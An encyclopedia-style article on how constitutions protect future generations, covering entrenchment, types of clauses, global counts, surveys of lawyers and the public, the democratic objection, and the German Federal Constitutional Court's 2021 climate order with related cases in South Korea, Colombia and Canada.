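# Constitutional protection of future generations and long-term interests

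## The question and the clauses constitutions already contain

Constitutional protection of future generations is the use of a state's highest law to protect the interests of people not yet born. Many constitutions already mention such people, most often in connection with the environment. Lawyers and political philosophers disagree about whether constitutions should protect them, and how. Some want explicit protections that later parliaments cannot easily remove. Others think later majorities should stay free to decide for themselves. Still others would protect the future indirectly, through the rights of living people and the duties of the state.

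People who do not exist yet cannot vote or sue. A claimant needs standing, the right to bring a case before a court, and courts have traditionally granted it to those who can show a loss or injury of their own. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, point out that elections reward politicians for meeting current demands and give them little incentive to deal with climate change or the long-run state of public finances. The German Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in its climate order of 24 March 2021, in a passage quoted by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, in *Spielräume des Gesetzgebers bei der Ausgestaltung des Klimaschutzrechts* (2026). The court said that democratic politics runs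 on short election periods and so tends to respond slowly to long-term ecological concerns, and that future generations have no voice of their own in it. Children cannot vote either, and writers on the subject often mention young people and future generations together, but a living child can be a claimant.

Thomas Jefferson asked in 1789 whether one generation may bind another, but the problem gained a dedicated research programme only recently. In January 2021 Winter, Schuett and colleagues published *Legal Priorities Research*, the agenda of the Legal Priorities Project. The project had started in 2020 and, according to the EA Forum, grew out of a Harvard Law School group devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Winter and colleagues argue that legal scholars neglect the important task of choosing carefully among research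 questions. Their focus areas are artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, institutional design (which includes constitutions) and research on research itself. The agenda reflects legal longtermism, the view that law and legal institutions ought to protect people in the far future. Researchers at the project, which later became the Institute for Law & AI, surveyed lawyers and the public on the subject, and two of them counted the constitutional clauses that already exist (Araújo and Koessler, *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, 2021).

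### Entrenchment and its degrees

A parliament can pass an ordinary statute to protect future people, but the next parliament can repeal it. A constitution can entrench a rule by making it harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority or a referendum. Entrenchment comes in degrees, which are unusually clear in Germany.

Ordinary laws, such as the Federal Climate Change Act, are at the lowest level, and a simple majority in the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, can amend them. The Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949, ranks above them. Article 79(2) requires any amendment to it to win two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. Parties with a little over a third of the seats in the Bundestag can therefore block any change to the constitution. The highest level is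 a core of the Basic Law that no majority may change. Article 79(3) rules out amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in legislation, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people.

Germany's clause on future generations is Article 20a of the Basic Law. Parliament inserted it in 1994, after proposals for a fundamental right to environmental protection had failed. In the English text on the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights page *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, the state must "protect the natural foundations of life and animals", "mindful also of its responsibility toward future generations". It must do this within the constitutional order, through legislation and, in accordance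 with law and justice, through executive and judicial action.

Article 20a appears to fall outside the Basic Law's unamendable core, even though it directly follows Article 20, whose principles are protected. In *Fragen zu einer möglichen Reform des Grundgesetzes* (2022), which examined several proposals to make the Basic Law greener, the parliamentary research service stressed that Article 79(3) protects the principles of Articles 1 "and" 20, not Articles 1 "to" 20. It added that even later insertions into Article 20 itself, such as the right of resistance added as Article 20(4) in 1968, are unprotected, because they rest on the will of an amending parliament, while the core rests on the will of those who made the constitution. By that reasoning, Article 20a, a separate article added by amendment 45 years after the founding, is also unprotected. Two thirds of each chamber could repeal it,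 as long as the repeal left human dignity and the other core principles intact.

By the same reasoning, today's legislators in Germany can give a new protection only the middle degree of entrenchment. One of the proposals before the research service would have declared Germany an "ecological" as well as a democratic and social state in Article 20(1). The service saw no obstacle to adding the word, but the same two-thirds majorities needed to add it could also have repealed it.

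This is true even of strongly worded clauses. Bhutan's 2008 constitution requires the country to keep at least sixty per cent of its land under forest "for all time". The duty is meant to be permanent, but how long it actually lasts depends on the procedure for amending the constitution and on whether anyone uses it.

### What the different clauses let a court do

How much a court can do with a clause is a separate question from how hard the clause is to repeal. Averchenkova and colleagues explain that judges consider a provision's wording and its place in the constitution. The examples in their paper range from ceremonial phrases to enforceable rights.

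The preamble to Kenya's 2010 constitution contains a ceremonial mention of future generations. In it, the people of Kenya call the environment their heritage and declare themselves "determined to sustain it for the benefit of future generations". A judge can use such words to choose between two readings of another article, but the words alone are unlikely to support an order against the government.

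Directive principles, which set out the aims that state policy should pursue, are slightly more useful to a court. Malawi's 1994 constitution directs the state to adopt policies that "accord full recognition to the rights of future generations". The word "rights" does not reliably indicate a clause's legal force. This clause is in a list of goals that the state is to reach "progressively", through policy and legislation, so a court can draw on it in interpretation but may still find that it cannot compel the legislature to act.

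A state duty binds the state without giving anyone in particular a right to claim it. In the Dominican Republic, the state has duties to prevent contamination and protect the environment "for the enjoyment of present and future generations". Such a clause gives courts a standard for judging a law or decision, if someone can bring the case. Article 20a of the Basic Law is such a clause. The German court held in 2021 that it is justiciable, meaning that a court can apply and enforce it. But *A Novel German Precedent for Protecting Future Generations* (Koessler and Araújo, 2021) points out that an individual still cannot sue over a breach of Article 20a alone and must also allege a breach of one of their own rights. The paper also notes that the clause is narrow in subject. Article 20a covers the natural environment, so it gives no obvious help to someone worried about the regulation of engineered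 pathogens, however many future lives those might put at risk.

Sometimes the obstacle to enforcing a clause lies in another law. Article 7bis of the Belgian constitution requires every level of government to pursue sustainable development, "taking into account the solidarity between the generations". But a special law lists the provisions that the Belgian Constitutional Court may enforce, and Article 7bis is not among them. *Constitutional Protections for Future Generations Among EU Member States* (Belderbos, 2025) reports that the court found in 2016 that it may still take the article into account when it reviews other constitutional rights, such as the right to a healthy environment. The court leaves the legislature wide discretion when it does so.

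A fundamental right goes further than a duty because an identifiable holder can assert it against the state. Bolivia's 2009 constitution gives everyone a right to a healthy environment and extends its exercise to "individuals and collectives of present and future generations". A living Bolivian can go to court under this article, but somebody else would have to do so for the unborn, and the wording leaves open who that would be. Kenya's constitution eases this problem through its procedural rules. Under Article 70, a person can go to court over a likely violation of the right to a clean and healthy environment without showing that anyone has suffered loss or injury. This removes the usual test for standing, which harm to people decades away could hardly ever meet. Kenya therefore has both a purely symbolic clause and a readily enforceable one, so a country's place on any scale of protection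 depends on which article one reads.

Some constitutions create a body or a fund, with or without also stating a principle. South Sudan's constitution requires the national government to set up a "Future Generation Fund" and finance it from the government's share of net oil revenue. This duty is more definite than a duty to protect nature, because a court can check whether the fund exists and receives oil money. An institution can also represent people who are not yet born. Hungary has an Ombudsman for Future Generations within the office of its Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. In a 2022 summary of their research for Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, Araújo and Koessler report that the ombudsman has conducted investigations, proposed legislation, and started and joined court proceedings. The office is weaker than the separate parliamentary commissioner it replaced, but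 it gives judges a party to hear on behalf of future generations.

### How many constitutions mention future generations

Araújo and Koessler examined all national written constitutions, past and present. They found that references to future generations had spread from a handful of constitutions to 81 out of 196 in 2021, or 41 per cent. The 196 are those of the 193 United Nations member states plus Kosovo, Palestine and Taiwan.

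They also analysed the words around each reference and found a change around 1990. Until 1989, future generations appeared mostly in preambles, alongside words such as "liberty", "justice", "prosperity" and "nation". The most common word, apart from "generations" itself, was "people". In provisions added from 1990 onwards, the most common word was "environment", and terms such as "needs", "protect", "measures" and "responsibility" became more frequent. The references also moved from the preambles into the operative articles. By 2021, Araújo and Koessler could classify most of them as state duties, while a few constitutions referred to rights.

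The current references mostly concern the environment, natural resources, societal values and public finance. Constitutions already covered these subjects by 1990, but drafters then began to frame them in terms of the people who would inherit the results. Norway's constitution requires long-term management of natural resources so that future generations will also enjoy a right to a healthy environment. Bhutan's requires the government to ensure that servicing the public debt "will not place an undue burden on future generations". Drafters have been less clear about whose descendants they mean. Uganda's constitution refers to future generations "of Ugandans", while the French Charter for the Environment refers to "future generations and other peoples" together.

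Araújo and Koessler see the spread of this language as part of a general move from nationalist constitutions towards a universalist style, close to that of international human rights treaties. The regions where it caught on fit this account. Many African states wrote new constitutions in the late twentieth century to replace ones that colonial powers had shaped, and they borrowed from treaties partly to signal their commitment to the international community. Donors also pushed for change, as when the International Monetary Fund urged Niger to create a constitutional fund for future generations. The formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe and Central Asia similarly wanted to show a new orientation when they rewrote their constitutions. Averchenkova and colleagues also point to borrowing between countries and from international law, and add that worsening climate change, pollution and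 species loss contributed.

This explanation fits the timing, though an analysis of wording cannot show whether countries adopted the clauses out of conviction or copied them from others. If many were copied, the number of clauses is weak evidence of how much any one country has decided to give up for its descendants.

Published totals differ. In their May 2021 post on the German order, Koessler and Araújo counted 70 constitutions, based on a search for "future generations", "coming generations" and "posterity". They described that research as still under way, and the 81 in the finished paper supersedes it. The International IDEA report of June 2026 mistakenly credits the same paper with the finding that "more than half" of the world's constitutions mentioned future generations by 2021. The paper's figure is 41 per cent. The error may have come from Koessler and Araújo's summary for Verfassungsblog,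 which uses "more than half" only for Eastern Europe and Central Asia.

In a newer count for the European Union, Belderbos found relevant provisions in 15 of the 27 member states in 2025, or 56 per cent. His test is looser, however, because he includes clauses on sustainable development, such as Belgium's, that need not mention future generations. He also includes Austria, whose 2013 commitment is in a law of constitutional rank outside the main constitutional text. His figure and the worldwide 41 per cent therefore measure different things, and the gap between them does not show growth since 2021.

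Any count of this kind measures recognition, which is only loosely related to protection. Article 216(5) of Poland's constitution forbids the state to take on loans that would push public debt above three fifths of annual economic output, and Germany's "debt brake" limits federal borrowing to 0.35 per cent of output. Neither rule mentions future generations, but both limit the debt that can be left to them, and do so more precisely than most clauses that do mention them.

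## The case for entrenchment and the democratic objection to it

A forest quota or a debt limit burdens living people for the benefit of future generations, who can give them nothing in return. The government that adopts such a policy cannot be sure its successors will keep it. The legal scholar Oren Perez describes this as a collective action problem between generations, in which each has an incentive to leave the work to the next (*Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). Voters who expect a later parliament to abandon a policy also have less reason to make sacrifices for it now. Entrenchment could make a commitment to the policy more credible.

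The philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy lists further benefits in *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts*, a 2016 special issue of the *Intergenerational Justice Review* on whether constitutions should be flexible or fixed. An independent body usually enforces a constitution, so the constitution can force politicians to look beyond the next election. It can also help governments and companies coordinate on problems such as climate change, where each would otherwise prefer to leave the work to others. A constitutional clause also signals to the public that a danger is serious, which may make people more willing to support far-sighted policies.

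### Winter's case for courts and broad norms

In *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, an October 2021 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, the project's founder argued that courts in liberal democracies look after people in a political minority, and that future people are in a similar position. They are far from a minority in number, but they have no votes and no lobby. Another reason he gave for focusing on courts was that others working on the long term were already concentrating on legislators. He was not sure that litigation would add much to, for example, technical work on AI safety, and he called this an ongoing question.

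The comparison with minorities is limited because nobody can consult people who will live in 2200, whereas a member of a minority can tell a court what she wants and correct the lawyers who speak for her. The comparison therefore works best for things almost anyone would need, such as a habitable climate, and less well for anything that depends on taste or belief.

Winter also considered whether a protection should be precise, like Germany's debt brake, or broad, like the duty in Article 20a. He thought precise norms might do more in the near term. But if people keep widening the circle of those they care about, as he thought historical trends suggest, judges can gradually read more into a broad norm, whereas a precise one will stay as it is. If moral concern shrinks instead, judges can just as easily read less into the broad norm.

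Winter preferred to argue that existing fundamental rights apply regardless of time, though he stressed that this preference was a guess. A right to life or health would then already limit what the state may do to someone born two centuries from now. This approach needs no new clause and so no two-thirds majority, but it needs judges who accept that people can have rights before they exist, which is disputed. Winter based his guess on the record. He thought the strongest actual protection had come from expanded environmental rights, in countries such as Germany and Brazil, rather than from the special funds and commissioners that some constitutions prescribe. He wanted more research, and possibly some test cases, before anyone relied on the idea.

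### What lawyers and the public want

Winter and Eric Martínez also tried to find out how many people share the basic aims of legal longtermism. They surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world and described the results in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Harris notes in a summary of the study that 88.6 per cent of the participants were professors and 80.4 per cent were at least somewhat liberal.

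Participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups and how much it should. For people living more than 100 years from now, they wanted about three times as much protection as they thought the law provides. This desired level was roughly what they thought living people already receive. They also wanted the law to protect living people more than they thought it does now, and to give them more protection than future people.

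Martínez and Winter also asked whether there are feasible and predictable ways for law to influence the distant future. Of the respondents, 74.5 per cent agreed that there are over a horizon of at least 100 years, and 40.9 per cent agreed for at least 1,000 years. According to a review of the survey on the Environmental Law Institute's website, 86 per cent said the same of environmental law at 100 years and 82 per cent of constitutional law, which came second. At 1,000 years, constitutional law fell to 43 per cent, behind environmental, international and property law.

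These answers contradict each other. Any mechanism in environmental law is also a legal mechanism, so agreement about environmental law should not exceed agreement about law in general. In the Hear This Idea interview, Winter said that he and Martínez suspected a conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific claim more likely than a general claim it implies. Harris suggests instead that the abstract question led the academics to underestimate what law can do. Either way, the percentages depend heavily on how the question is asked, and they are a poor guide to what law will achieve over a century, partly because legal academics have no special training in forecasting.

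The survey also covered five constitutional mechanisms: a ban on discrimination against future generations, a commission to oversee their protection, an explicit state goal, explicit standing, and a requirement to spend 1 per cent of GDP on protecting humanity from existential risks (extinction or a comparable catastrophe). The spending rule and explicit standing scored highest, but the differences were small, so this is weak evidence for choosing one mechanism over another.

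Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,061 adults in the United States the same two rating questions. They also asked which groups should have the right to sue in at least some cases. The study covered nine groups, five of which appear here.

| Group | Current protection (0–100) | Desired protection (0–100) | Should be able to sue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
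| People in the country | 61.9 | 93.7 | 90.6 |
| The environment | 40.4 | 84.8 | 60.5 |
| People living up to 100 years from now | 34.4 | 70.0 | 43.8 |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 24.9 | 63.0 | 41.4 |
| Corporations | 79.7 | 48.1 | 66.7 |

In their post, Martínez and Winter say that the gap between current and desired protection is larger for people in the far future than for any other group. Among the American adults, the ratio of desired to current protection is highest for far-future people, at about 2.5 against 2.1 for the environment, but the gap in points is larger for the environment, at 44 against 38. The column on lawsuits matters more for constitutional design. Most of these Americans wanted the law to do much more for future people, but fewer than half supported letting them sue, one of the two mechanisms that the legal academics rated highest.

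Support may be broader elsewhere. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) reports on 2,938 laypeople in ten countries, including Chile, Japan, South Africa and South Korea. They widely favoured more legal protection for future people, and personhood and standing for at least some of them. In some lawmaking scenarios, they put the interests of future people above those of present people.

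Martínez and Winter go too far in concluding that legal longtermism has a "democratic mandate". The studies show that people of different ages, countries and politics like the idea of protecting the future, though critics might have expected them to find it eccentric. But participants could rate protection highly on a scale from 0 to 100 without giving anything up. The American participants wanted more protection for every group except corporations, and in the rating questions they did not have to say which group should give something up or whether a future majority should be unable to repeal the protection.

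Popularity is also an odd argument for entrenchment, because if most voters want to protect the future, they can elect a parliament that does so by ordinary law. Martínez and Winter would probably answer that people do not act on this wish. They list several biases that get in the way, including present bias, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and scope insensitivity, the failure to care more about a problem when it affects many more people. On this account, a constitution helps voters keep to what they want on reflection. That argument is reasonable when people bind themselves, but a constitution also binds people who never took part in the decision.

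### In dubio pro futura

Christoph Bublitz and Winter have proposed a more modest way to use the courts. Their *In Dubio Pro Futura* ("when in doubt, for the future"), published on Verfassungsblog in 2022, proposes that where the law allows several equally acceptable answers, judges should choose the one most favourable to humanity's long-term interests. The rule would apply only after every other legal rule had failed to produce a single answer. It is modelled on *in dubio pro reo*, the German rule that a court must find for the defendant if the facts of a criminal case remain in doubt.

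Suppose that a statute requires a safety permit for research on "pathogens dangerous to humans". A laboratory modifies an animal virus that might be able to infect people, a regulator orders it to stop until it has a permit, and the laboratory sues. The judge first looks at the wording, purpose and history of the statute, and at earlier cases. Only if these leave it equally acceptable to read the phrase as covering the virus or as excluding it must the judge ask which reading is better for humanity in the long run. Requiring the permit could prevent an accident that starts a pandemic, but the laboratory may be developing a vaccine against the next pandemic, and the permit may delay it by two years. To settle the uncertain question of law, the judge would therefore have to answer a question of virology that is also uncertain.

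Bublitz and Winter anticipate this difficulty and suggest that a council for the future of humanity might one day advise courts, and that judges should meanwhile follow bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. This makes the rule easier to apply to greenhouse gas emissions than to the virus, because the direction of the long-term interest is usually clear for emissions.

Bublitz and Winter also argue that the rule takes away nobody's rights, because each party is entitled to an acceptable decision and still gets one. But the laboratory becomes less likely to win, and a company that regularly creates long-term risks would lose most of its close cases. Another objection is that the future is not a legal consideration at all. They reply that when the law doesn't settle a case, something else already does, and studies suggest that it may be the judge's politics or even the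 time of day. An openly stated tie-breaker is better than that. It gives a judge who favours one outcome a reason to find the law unclear, though an appeal court could correct the more blatant cases. Those who believe, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin did, that every legal question has one right answer will think that the rule never applies.

The rule does little to limit democracy when the unclear text is a statute. A parliament that dislikes the result in the virus case can rewrite the definition of a dangerous pathogen by simple majority, but it has no such remedy when judges apply the rule to an unclear clause of the constitution.

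### Jefferson's question

Thomas Jefferson put the basic democratic objection in a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789. He opens by asking "whether one generation of men has a right to bind another" and remarks that nobody on either side of the Atlantic seems to have raised the question (quoted in Tremmel, *Constitutions as non tyrannical contracts*). Jefferson thought that no generation has such a right, and he proposed that a constitution should need fresh approval every 19 years.

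Even with good intentions, people who entrench a clause for the sake of their descendants are deciding for those descendants, who will have to live with the result. If 60 per cent of both German chambers come to think that Article 20a does harm, they will be unable to repeal it. Hohnerlein (2024), in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, describes critics who accept only British-style parliamentary sovereignty, under which a simple majority can change any law. They argue that people disagree deeply about values and about which values matter most, and that democracy means letting majorities settle such disagreements.

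Founders also make mistakes. The editors of the Intergenerational Justice Review issue cite the United States Constitution's protection of the slave trade, which was wrong from the start, and the right to bear arms, whose effects changed as automatic weapons replaced the firearms of 1790. Clauses about the future are especially prone to mistakes because their drafters have to guess what later people will need. If a constitution of 1980 had banned nuclear power to spare later generations the waste, those generations might now be more worried about carbon dioxide and want the reactors. Values also change. A reader commenting on Martínez and Winter's post gave attitudes to homosexuality and drugs as examples, and doubted that ideas about what future generations need would be any more stable.

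A precise clause is likely to become outdated. Drafters can reduce that risk by using broad language, as Winter prefers, but in most systems a court must then decide what the language requires. This transfers power to judges whom voters cannot remove and parliament cannot overrule without a supermajority. Better drafting cannot remove this trade-off, which is the most serious difficulty for entrenchment.

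### Replies to Jefferson

Jefferson's remedy, a vote every 19 years, does not meet his own standard of consent. Shai Agmon, writing in the Intergenerational Justice Review issue, observes that citizens who come of age after the vote, and those who lost it, would still live under laws they never accepted. The same is true of ordinary statutes, so an objection based on consent would count against nearly all law. An opponent of entrenchment can avoid this problem by requiring only that a simple majority be able to repeal a law. A young citizen who never consented to an old statute can help repeal it that way, but she cannot do so with an entrenched constitutional clause.

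A more far-reaching reply is that inaction also binds future generations. Rose, in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, argues that full self-determination for future generations is impossible, because whatever living people do will affect them. He recommends "reflective paternalism", which means considering their interests in present decisions while ensuring that the constitution lets them govern themselves. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) adds that democracies can revise some decisions but never reverse them. Species that die out because no clause protected their forest are lost permanently, whereas a later parliament can repeal such a clause.

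This reply shows that leaving things alone is not neutral, but the case for using a constitution rather than a statute also depends on expecting later majorities to neglect the people who come after them. A clause adopted today restricts voters in 2060 partly for the benefit of people in 2100, and the voters of 2060 will have the same reasons to favour themselves as voters do now.

Defenders of entrenchment can also point out that later generations can change an amendable clause. González-Ricoy knew of no clause for future generations that a constitution had placed beyond all amendment. Change is difficult, however, where amendment takes two thirds of each chamber, as in Germany. González-Ricoy rejects sunset clauses, which expire on a fixed date unless renewed, because long-term policies depend on stability. He is more open to regular constitutional conventions, provided they are inclusive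 and deliberate carefully.

Daniel Bertram's *Extratemporal Jurisdiction* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) offers a way to limit the power of judges. He thinks courts should normally refuse to rule on harm in the distant future, because elected politicians or specialised institutions are better placed to deal with speculative scenarios. But a court should hear a case if the claimants can plausibly show a threat to basic political rights or to the institutions that make democratic decisions possible. Severe climate change might meet this test, since democracy depends on a relatively stable earth system, but poor preparation for a pandemic would not be enough by itself, even though it would probably affect many rights.

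Bertram's test decides only whether a court may hear the case, and the claimants could still lose. It answers Jefferson's objection better than a general duty to the future does, because the judge intervenes so that later majorities can still choose. Its weak point is the word "plausibly". Heavy public debt also limits what a later parliament can do, and a court that accepted debt as a plausible threat to democratic institutions would soon be reviewing budgets.

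### Commitments outside the constitution

Perez doubts that constitutions are the best place for long-term promises, because amending one uses up scarce political capital, later majorities may still undo the change, and national law is poorly suited to global problems and perhaps to risks from AI. He describes several alternatives.

The climate acts of the United Kingdom and New Zealand are ordinary statutes. Each creates an independent body that advises the government and monitors its progress, and parliament reviews the results. A later government can cut the body's budget or abolish it, but Perez expects that this would damage the government politically. These acts make it harder to abandon a policy quietly, but they leave the decision to a simple majority, so Jefferson's objection largely does not apply to them. For the same reason, they offer little protection against a government that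 is willing to accept the political damage.

Companies can make commitments across borders by joining private schemes, such as standards for disclosing carbon emissions. Perez and a co-author mapped 41 private regulators and 92 treaty instruments and found 472 citations. Perez argues that these links give the standards authority and make it harder for any one scheme to weaken its rules. But the standards bind only those who sign up.

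Physical infrastructure can last longer than a rule. As mayor of New York, Michael Bloomberg required schools to teach music, but a successor could easily drop the requirement. The council of Orange, in New South Wales, Australia, invested in a purpose-built conservatorium, which would be much harder to abolish. Perez also imagines software contracts that execute automatically and that nobody can revoke.

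He recognises that these devices can lock in bad policies as well as good ones. He therefore wants stricter deliberation before anyone adopts them, and a release mechanism in case they go wrong. These safeguards are most needed for the software contracts, because courts, parliaments and protesters have little control over code that runs by itself. Later generations bound by such code would lack even the two-thirds vote by which Germans can change most of their constitution.

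## Rights for unborn people and the German climate ruling of 2021

The rights of people who are already alive can also protect the future. The best-known example is the German Federal Constitutional Court's climate ruling, *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, in which the court relied on articles that had been in the Basic Law for decades. The order decided four complaints by 45 individuals and two environmental associations. Eleven people in Germany brought the first complaint together with the associations. The others came from ten German minors, nine people living on islands or near the coast, and fifteen people in Bangladesh and Nepal.

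The complainants were challenging the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019. It required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and it set annual emission amounts for each sector of the economy through 2030. For the period after 2030, it set only a distant goal of greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050 and required the government to set further annual amounts by ordinance in 2025. The complainants wanted much faster cuts.

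### The duty to protect and Article 20a

The complainants mainly argued that the state had failed to protect their lives, health and property. The court agreed that the Basic Law obliges the state to protect people against climate change. But parliament may choose the means, and the court finds a breach only if the state has done nothing, has taken measures that are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or has fallen significantly short of the goal of protection. The Act met this test. It would have failed if it had not aimed at climate neutrality or had relied only on adaptation, such as flood defences. Parliament had adopted the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C, and the court accepted this because the science left room for judgement.

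In *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, Buser (2022) criticizes how the court handled uncertainty about tipping points, the levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system changes drastically. The court treated uncertainty about where these points lie as a reason to give parliament more freedom. Buser argues that the state should instead have to show that it will very probably avoid reaching them. His rule would bring judges closer to choosing the temperature goal, although he would still leave the choice of measures to politicians.

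Although Article 20a gives individuals no rights, the court held that it is justiciable. It reasoned that the article could not restrain short-term politics if short-term politics alone determined what it required. As a standard, the court used the Paris goal in the Act, which it treated as parliament's own definition of what Article 20a requires. Parliament may redefine the goal, but it must do so openly and justify any weaker goal, for example with new evidence that warming is less harmful than scientists feared. This gives later majorities more freedom than a temperature limit written into the constitution would.

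### The carbon budget

The court then had to convert temperature limits into amounts of emissions. Warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so each temperature limit corresponds to a remaining emissions budget. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the world's budget from 2018 at 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) for a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C, and at 1,170 gigatonnes for 2°C. The German Advisory Council on the Environment aimed for 1.75°C and gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1 per cent of the world's population, which came to a national budget of 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020.

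The annual amounts in the Act added up to about 7 gigatonnes of all greenhouse gases by 2030. CO2 makes up about 88 per cent of German emissions, so the Act allowed roughly 0.88 × 7 = 6.2 gigatonnes of CO2. That left about 0.5 gigatonnes for all the years after 2030, or "less than 1 gigatonne" in the court's more cautious wording. At the emission levels expected for 2031, this would barely last another year. Two of the complaints were based on a budget of only 3.465 gigatonnes, which the emissions allowed by the Act would have used up well before 2030.

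Even so, the court did not find a violation of Article 20a. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could by itself change the global budget by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Germany's 1.1 per cent share of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, about two thirds of its budget. The court therefore required parliament to take the Advisory Council's figure into account but did not enforce it as a limit. Buser replies that a share based on population is already generous to an industrialised country, since most other methods also count past emissions or the ability to pay. He thinks the court could have used the figure as an upper limit, and that without such a figure judges cannot meaningfully check whether a reduction plan is fair.

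### An effect on later freedom

The complaints succeeded because of the burden of climate policy rather than the damage from climate change. Almost everything people do still causes emissions. Article 20a obliges the state to reach climate neutrality, so it will have to restrict more and more of these activities as the emissions budget runs out. CO2 also stays in the atmosphere, so a later parliament cannot restore the part of the budget that an earlier one has used. The court concluded that the emissions allowed until 2030 already had an "advance interference-like effect" on the complainants' freedom after 2030.

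A girl who is 15 in 2021 might be driving to work ten years later. A ban on petrol cars would affect her little if clean transport were widely available by then, but she could lose her job if the country had used up its carbon budget without developing any. She cannot wait until 2031 to complain, because by then nobody could undo the emissions that used up the budget.

Once the court had found this effect, the state had to justify it. A law that interferes with a fundamental right must comply with the rest of the constitution, so a living person's complaint can bring Article 20a before the court. The law must also be proportionate, and the Act was not. The court held that one generation may not use up much of the budget while bearing little of the burden itself if this leaves later generations with drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom.

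All eight judges agreed on a modest remedy. They gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to regulate the period from 2031 and left the 55 per cent target in force. The Federal Constitutional Court explained in its press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), that a single government plan in 2025 might come too late and was not required to cover a long enough period.

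Only the individual complainants living in Germany won. The associations had no standing, and the people in Bangladesh and Nepal lost this part of the case because German restrictions after 2030 will not apply to them. The court said that the right to life can oblige the state to protect future generations, but that this duty has a "solely objective dimension" because unborn people have no fundamental rights in the present. Nobody can therefore lodge a constitutional complaint on their behalf. This is a setback for Winter's preferred approach, in which existing rights would apply regardless of when a person lives.

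The complainants' victory also depended on Article 20a, although the court found no breach of it. Their future freedom is at risk largely because that article will force the state to cut emissions. If two thirds of both chambers voted to repeal it, the complainants' argument would lose much of its basis, but the state would still have a duty to protect life and health.

### What followed in Germany

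Parliament did more than the court had asked. Buser reports that the government's 2021 amendment raised the emissions reduction target for 2030 to 65 per cent, added a target of 88 per cent for 2040 and brought climate neutrality forward to 2045, partly to meet European Union law. He argues that parliament "trapped itself", since it would now need new scientific evidence to justify weakening the targets.

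A second amendment, in 2024, kept these targets but weakened their enforcement. Previously, a ministry whose sector exceeded its annual emissions limit had to propose immediate measures. Now the government has to act only if projections show, two years in a row, that total emissions up to 2030 will be too high. Environmental groups challenged this change in the Constitutional Court in September 2024. The court had already limited the reach of its order in January 2022, when it refused to hear young people's complaints against several federal states. It reasoned that no law set how much CO2 an individual state may emit, so state parliaments had no budget to use up too quickly.

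Two further complaints followed in the autumn of 2026. Kirchner (2026), in *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*, reports that four young tenants and the organisation Deutsche Umwelthilfe are challenging a new buildings law, which they say allows fossil-fuel heating for decades. On 30 November the environmental association BUND, which had taken part in the 2021 case, filed the other complaint together with individuals. According to Jendrischik (2026), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz*, it challenges the buildings law, support for gas power plants, and a law on carbon capture and storage. BUND (2026) argues that the right to freedom requires a rapid exit from coal, oil and gas, and that carbon storage only prolongs their use. Both were pending in early December 2026.

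These cases are harder than the 2021 one because they challenge particular measures. The court said in 2021 that missing the 2030 target would not in itself violate the constitution, because parliament could still adjust its measures. The complainants will probably have to show that these three laws commit Germany to more emissions than its remaining carbon budget allows.

### South Korea, Colombia and Canada

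South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar result on 29 August 2024, but by different reasoning. The country's climate law set a target for 2030 but none for 2031 to 2049. The court upheld the 2030 target, held that the later gap was unconstitutional because it shifted the burden to the future, and gave the legislature until the end of February 2026 to fill it. It relied on the constitutional right to a healthy environment and the state's duty to protect that right. Because it accepted an argument from the duty to protect, which had failed in Germany, it did not need the idea of an advance effect on freedom. One of the claimants was a 20-week-old foetus when the case was filed and a small child by the time of the judgment.

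Colombia's Supreme Court had gone further in April 2018, in a case that 25 children and young adults brought over deforestation in the Amazon. It held that the deforestation violated fundamental rights, including those of future generations, and recognised the Colombian Amazon as a holder of rights. The court gave the government four months to draw up action plans and five to negotiate an agreement between the generations, with the claimants taking part. It counted the young claimants among the future generations it was protecting, so it did not have to decide whether unborn people could have won alone.

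In Canada, the trial in *La Rose* began on 26 October 2026. The young claimants argue that the federal government's climate policy violates their own rights to life, liberty and security of the person. The case will test how far living people's rights can constrain climate policy in a country whose constitution has no equivalent of Article 20a.

### Can unborn people hold rights?

Pinto e Netto (2026), in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, agrees with the German court that unborn people cannot hold rights, because she considers the category of future generations too indeterminate. Some writers include living children, while others mean people born centuries from now. She thinks limiting the term to people not yet born does not help much, because those born in ten years and those born in a hundred may have conflicting interests, and nobody knows how either group will want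 to live. A judge who weighs one right against another has to know whose rights they are and how badly a law affects them.

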